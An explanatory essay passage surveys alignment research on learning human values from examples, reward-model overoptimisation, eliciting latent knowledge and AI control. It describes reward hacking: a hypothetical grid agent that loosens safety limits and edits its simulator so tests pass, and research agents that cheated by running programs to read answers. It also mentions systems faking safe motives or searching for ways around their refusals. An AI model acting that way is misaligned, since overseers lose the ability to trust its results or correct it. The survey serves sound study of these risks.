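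They also acknowledge that heads can disagree over unrelated features, as long as both fit the labelled examples. One head might rely on the bird and the other on the colour of the sky, which raises the question about the wind again.

Armstrong's 2026 programme on value generalisation, the successor to this work, starts from that difficulty. Almost every situation is new in some respect, so a system must first recognise when a situation is new in a way that bears on what people value, and stop when it finds one. It must then work out which values and concepts are relevant, so that it can ask a question that makes the situation clear to a person. In the last stage, it would extend people's values with less and less help. Armstrong calls the early results promising but has kept details of the method private, so the results are hard to compare with ACE's published ones.

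### Treating instructions as evidence

People who write a reward function instead of giving examples leave the same kind of gap, because they test it only in the situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests her reward function on a map of grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and if it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through.

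Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the map they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the true reward the robot would earn on the training map by following the stated reward. β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at choosing a stated reward that makes V high.

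The training map has no lava, so V is the same whether the true value of crossing a square of lava is −10, 0 or +10. Alice's reward gives no evidence about which is right, so if the three seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do.

A robot that is unsure whether the reward for lava is −10, 0 or +10 may still cross it. If it goes by the average, which is zero, it will treat lava as harmless and take any short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each route by the worst of the rewards it considered possible. If a short cut across lava saves time worth 4 points but could lose 10, the robot goes round.

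In simulations this robot avoided the lava much more reliably than one that followed the reward literally. It did so even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot headed for lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The cautious robot had to make a harder inference, because the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

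The method also guarded against a reward that relied on the wrong sensor. Two sensors agreed about every square on the training map, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour. In the test, one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors classified as the target.

A robot that always plans for the worst also avoids good surprises. It would avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be key to solving this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up the idea by having the designer compare possible reward functions.

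### Guessing the purpose instead of asking

Background knowledge can make some questions unnecessary. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the next class needs modelling clay. A robot that judges by appearance may pack a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and one that judges by name may pack a toothbrush.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer a person's purpose, such as "pack art supplies", from descriptions of the movements they preferred and those they did not. When the robot later meets a new object, the language model judges whether the object plays the same role for that purpose as one in the training examples. Clay does, so the robot scores packing the clay as it would score packing the paintbrush, and it treats the toothbrush as a distraction.

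The team tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often each method picked which of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% when packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by 7% in two simpler tasks.

GIFT picks one purpose without checking it. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first would include clay. Amin and colleagues note that the language model's descriptions vary unpredictably in how general they are, and that GIFT neither measures its confidence nor abstains when confidence is low. They leave asking the user questions to future work.

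### Do chatbots ask the right question?

A chatbot can ask questions in plain words and knows enough about people to avoid asking about irrelevant details such as the wind, but it may still miss the question that matters. *QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, tested models on reasoning problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact, with a list of possible questions to choose from. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They could often solve the same problem once they were given the missing fact, so being able to solve a complete problem didn't ensure that they could tell what was missing from an incomplete one.

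Ordinary training also discourages questions. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and a reply that only asks a question looks less useful than a confident answer, even one based on a guess. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead had a simulated user continue the conversation during training and rewarded each reply according to how well the whole conversation turned out. In a trial with 201 people, the resulting model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

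Some AI agents now often stop to ask questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic of its coding agent Claude Code, found that on the most complex tasks the agent paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. The agent can therefore ask without being prompted to, but these figures don't measure how many important questions it failed to ask.

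### When the teacher can't tell

All these methods assume that the person who answers can tell a good case from a bad one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, examines what happens when the person can't.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A powerful AI system operates the vault's many locks and traps, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. To forecast well, the predictor has to represent what is happening in the room. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage would still show a diamond, but the predictor's internal state could contain the fact that the real one is gone.

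The owners want to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch footage and label examples with the right answers. Two different reporters fit these labels. The direct translator puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would say.

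| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | No | Yes | Yes |

If the examples contain only the first two situations, their labels fit both the translator, which is the intended rule, and the simulator. The two reporters disagree about the third situation, which makes it a natural contrast case for the learner to ask about. The person looks at the footage and answers that the diamond is there. A learner that keeps a list of fitting rules will then cross out the translator, so asking does more harm than not asking.

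This is a harder version of the problem of raters who see only part of what happened. Taylor and colleagues had described a simpler case, in which engineers train a system to bring someone lunch, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. If the system can make an object that looks and weighs like a sandwich, the training examples don't distinguish providing lunch from providing a convincing fake.

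Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for ways to favour the translator and found a possible failure for each. For example, trainers could penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, since simulating a person seems to require a lot. But if the predictor understands the world in very unfamiliar terms, translating those terms could take even more computation. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail. These possible failures don't mean that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

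Experiments on faked measurements give some evidence about easier cases. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a benchmark that also involves a diamond in a vault. The measurements were always accurate in a trusted set of examples, but in the rest they might have been faked to hide a bad outcome. ACE learned from both sets, though only the trusted examples were labelled, and came within one percentage point of the best method at ranking real successes above fakes. On a second task, with computer-generated stories, it beat the simpler methods but not the best one.

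The experimenters could choose between the heads without asking anyone to recognise a fake, because tampering in the benchmark happens only when the outcome is bad. Whenever one head detects a success and the other doesn't, the second must be right. In real use, someone would have to know a similar fact about how the cases arose, and would also need a set of examples with no tampering.

### Strong pupils and weak teachers

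Researchers can't yet check what a superhuman system knows in cases no person understands, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment with weaker models as a stand-in. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they had a small model act as teacher by labeling examples, some of them incorrectly, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model would copy the mistakes if it learned "what the teacher would say", but would do better than its teacher if it learned the task itself.

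They measured how much of the gap the pupil closed:

(pupil's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the pupil 70%, and the strong model would have scored 80% with correct labels, the result is a half.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 closed about half the gap. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers, it closed nearly 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to learning values.

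Burns and colleagues warned that using a small model in place of human teachers may make the problem too easy. A small model's peculiar mistakes are hard to imitate, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to imitate human mistakes very easily. It would then be more likely to learn the rule "what the labeller would say" from human teachers than from the small model in the experiment.

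In a later paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model label the examples itself, without a teacher. Their method searched for labels that were consistent and that the model could predict from one another. In tests of mathematics and truthfulness, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The method failed for a concept that was not already prominent in the model, such as one person's liking for poems that mention the sun. Without outside labels, nothing directs the model to that rule over others that are equally consistent.

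Callum Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built three kinds of example sets. In the first, some other feature was more prominent than truth; in the second, one verdict was much more common; and in the third, some questions had no definite answer. No method they tried performed reliably on any of the three. Combining several predictors or adding labels from easy cases only partly helped.

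In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had made progress on the original problem. Two researchers spent a week improving known methods on small open models and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, proposing and testing their own ideas, closed 97%. Their best method also closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

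Some of the agents also scored well without solving the problem. In the coding task, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the right answers. The experimenters could recognise this as cheating, and could score every idea the agents had, because they had the correct labels. Nobody would have correct labels for the diamond behind the picture, because anyone labelling that case would mark the diamond as still there.

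## Does a small error in the learned rule matter?

Some errors in a learned rule will survive both explanations and questions, and how much harm they do depends on how the system uses the rule. Suppose the lodger still goes by printed dates. When clearing out the owner's fridge, the lodger will occasionally throw away a cheese that is still good. But if the owner also asks the lodger to do the shopping, and the lodger buys whatever has the longest time left before its date, the fridge will fill up with tins. The rule hasn't changed, but the lodger used to apply it only to food the owner had chosen, and now uses it to choose from everything in the supermarket.

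### One case in 10,000

Suppose a learned rule scores every possible case correctly except for 1 in 10,000, which are bad cases that it scores higher than any good case. A system that uses the rule to judge cases as they come up will be wrong about 1 in 10,000 of them on average, far below the 5% tolerance used earlier in the sample-size formula. A system that generates n random candidates and picks the one with the highest score will pick a bad case whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^n.

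| Candidates | Chance that the search picks a bad case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A more accurate rule has the same problem in a larger search. If the rule overrates 1 case in 100,000, a search through 100,000 candidates still picks a bad one 63% of the time. Searching ten times as many candidates without raising that risk requires cutting the error rate to a tenth, which takes about ten times as many examples by the sample-size formula.

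The direction of the error matters too. If the rule wrongly gave its lowest score to 1 good case in 10,000, the search would skip that case and pick another good one.

### What the rule leaves out

A search can also lead to outcomes unlike anything in the examples. Soares illustrates this with three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In nearly all of human experience, such objects have been people, about two metres tall. If a machine's goal counts only the number of objects, nothing in that goal keeps their size or moral worth from changing. The material in one two-metre figure would make a billion figures two millimetres tall, and the smallest things that can mimic happiness have little moral worth.

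Soares compares this to linear programming, a method of maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits. There is always a best solution at a corner of the range of possibilities. Soares also quotes a similar point by Stuart Russell. If a goal depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables.

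As with the burning building, adding prohibitions does not remove the problem. If the designers forbid mechanical figures, the machine might drug people instead, because it is still searching for ways to get a high count. This argument assumes that the machine searches every outcome it could bring about. Soares thought building a system that "doesn't push so hard" was promising but did not pursue the idea in that report.

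### Measuring the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known early experiments on what happens when a system searches harder for answers that a reward model scores highly. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that a small reward model scored highest.

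As n grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. The gain in quality followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from the language model's usual ones. α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce the gain as d grows. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Picking from a set of answers raises d slowly, from 2.4 with 1,000 answers to only 3.2 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, can raise it much further, and it produced a similar rise and fall in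 the gain.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. As we select for higher scores, average quality then rises half as much as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from shortcuts that work on the training examples but fail beyond them. For instance, if a reward model has learned that longer answers are always better, a hard enough search for high scores will find answers that are far too long.

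The large reward model was itself only a stand-in for people. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided this weakness by using questions with known answers. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The researchers also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learned to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The larger its prediction error on a new answer, the more they subtracted from that answer's score.

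| Test | Reward model: best accuracy | Reward model: 512 answers | Reward model and penalty: 512 answers | Penalty alone: 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed much of the decline, even though the second network had trained only on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score.

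More training data allows a harder search, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the earlier kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers to each question. The best gain from any search grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. A formula with ln M, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Their theory suggests that the number of answers searched should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, as it did in the simple calculation with 1 case in 10,000.

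Developers can also collect fresh judgments on the new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated, under simplifying assumptions, that k rounds of this would add βd ln k to the final quality. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains from retraining in practice.

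### Do more judges help?

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that averaging reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. Reward models built on separately pretrained networks worked better together than ones that differed only in their fine-tuning.

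The benefit depends on how closely the errors are correlated. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 1.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about training. As developers add reward models, a system trained on their average approaches the best possible one if the errors cancel out. If the reward models share a bias, it approaches the system that is best according to the bias.

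In one test, Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Averaging the scores of five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model, and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. It still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, although about 37% of them had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

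Comparing judges' answers can't reveal an error they all share, just as comparing several networks couldn't reveal a wrong rule they had all learned. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

### A theorem about catastrophe

These experiments involve bad answers to ordinary questions, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when an imperfect goal leads a very capable system to disaster. It considers goals that score outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The designer supplies the goal once, in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

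One example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that took random actions would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

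Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t. The threshold lies between the value of acting with no knowledge at all, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the much lower value of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the goal must contain at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u))]

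bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here u is slightly more than the average value of pursuing an unrelated goal, and p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. The part in square brackets reflects the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer also needs alternatives. If each has a one in a million chance of being possible, the designer needs about a million of them.

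If t is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the goal needs about 2.3 million bits, which is less than the text of most novels. But in Marklund and colleagues' example, an outcome is the whole future record of the coding agent's work, and they suggest that specifying just one might take terabytes. It would be impossible to supply a million or more times that amount.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. Under that assumption, examples give no information about new cases, just as in the smile example when all 65,536 rules were allowed. It is therefore unsurprising that the designer has to specify so much.

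A second version lets the learner generalise by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, the values of different groups are unrelated, and p becomes the chance that the system could reach a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together. But a broad group, such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", could be easy to reach. If some version of that outcome is almost always possible, p is close to 1, and the requirement in the numerical example falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much danger there is when a learner generalises well.

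Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal containing very little information can still be useful if the system stays close enough to its starting behaviour. This fits the measurements, which rose before they fell. They leave open what happens when the system keeps learning from people while it acts, and whether the same danger applies to systems that stop learning after training.

### Typical faces and extreme faces

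In 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that neural networks might learn human values just as well as they have learned human faces. They generate convincing faces without leaving out anything important, even though nobody can write a definition of a face.

Soares objected that one should ask for the most face-like image possible. A program that adjusts an image to get the highest score from a face detector can produce something grotesque. In the online debate that followed, defenders of the analogy answered that nobody generates faces this way. A face generator turns random numbers into an image, and setting those numbers to their most probable values gives a normal face.

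Critics replied that the most probable result is not the best one. To get an excellent essay rather than the most probable one, they said, a person needs a judge of essays that still works when a system searches hard for high scores. Defenders pointed out that image generators can combine scoring with probability by using a detector to steer the image while keeping it similar to real pictures. The critics accepted that this works for faces, which are common in the training data, but expected it to fail for anything far from that data. They thought that many of the futures people would most want are far from the training data.

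Yu and colleagues tested a similar compromise, a penalty for unusual answers. It worked because correct answers to their questions were fairly typical of what the model wrote. A system asked for a cure that no one has found can't rely on the correct answer being typical. The analogy with faces is good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples, but it doesn't show that the learned concept will stay accurate when a system searches hard for answers that fit it.

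### Rules for actions

Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws could be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, published in November 2025, argues that developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, a goal that tolerates more error. It matters most that the system refuses opportunities to escape human control, which is a judgment about actions rather than about which distant outcomes are best. Its motives for refusing can be strange, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

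This would avoid the search problem only if the system isn't looking for ways around its own refusals. Suppose its rule wrongly permits 1 harmful plan in 10,000. A system that comes across a few harmful options a year will probably refuse them all. A system that wants something the rule forbids, and considers 100,000 harmful ways to get it, will almost certainly find one the rule permits. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and adds that a system might only pretend to have safe motives, and that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do the first time a mistake could be disastrous.

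The arguments on each side assume different things about the system:

| Argument | How hard the system searches | Whether people can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's three quantities | Through everything it could bring about | Prohibitions don't change what it is looking for |
| The theorem of Marklund and colleagues | Until it finds the plan with the highest score | Not after the designer has set the goal |
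| The analogy with faces | It stays close to typical examples | The analogy doesn't address this |
| Carlsmith's argument | Not hard for long-term outcomes | During development, but not after a disastrous first mistake |

Correction can make a large difference even when the system searches many candidates. In the example with 1 bad case in 10,000, a search through 100,000 candidates turns up about ten bad cases. If a person checks the highest-scoring candidates before the system acts, and can recognise a bad one, they will reject about ten before reaching a good one. But if the bad cases look good to the person, like the picture in front of the camera in the diamond vault, the person will approve the first one.
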